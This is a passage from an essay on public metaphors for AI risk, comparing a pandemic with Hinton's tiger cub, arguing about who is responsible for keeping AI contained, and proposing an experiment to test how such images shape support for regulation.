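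A pandemic is easier to take seriously because most adults have lived through one. It also fits AI fairly well, since it can kill without intent, it spreads through copies, and small outbreaks can give warning of large ones. The experiment on crime suggests that comparing AI to a disease might also lead people to favour monitoring and prevention. But the comparison doesn't show what we would lose by keeping AI out, because hundreds of millions of people want AI and nobody wants a virus. Memories of lockdowns may also divide an audience before the speaker gets to AI.

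Of the four comparisons, Hinton's tiger cub is the most useful for discussing who is to blame. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called it "the best way to understand it emotionally". In the same interview, he criticised big companies for lobbying against regulation and wanted the public to put pressure on governments. The comparison suits those points because somebody chose to keep the cub. Some members of the public have made similar comparisons, including a participant in Cheng and colleagues' study who likened AI to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous.

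Hinton says that *we* have the cub, however, which implies that everyone owns it. It would be more accurate to say that a few neighbours are raising tigers, expect to make a lot of money from them, and are responsible for the fence. Most people would then ask about licences, inspections and who pays if a tiger gets out. Legislators face similar questions about AI.

Researchers could compare these images fairly cheaply. They could give several groups the same facts about AI, adding a different image for every group except one, which would get no image. They could then compare the groups' answers about who is responsible for AI, whether anyone can stop it, and which specific laws they would support.
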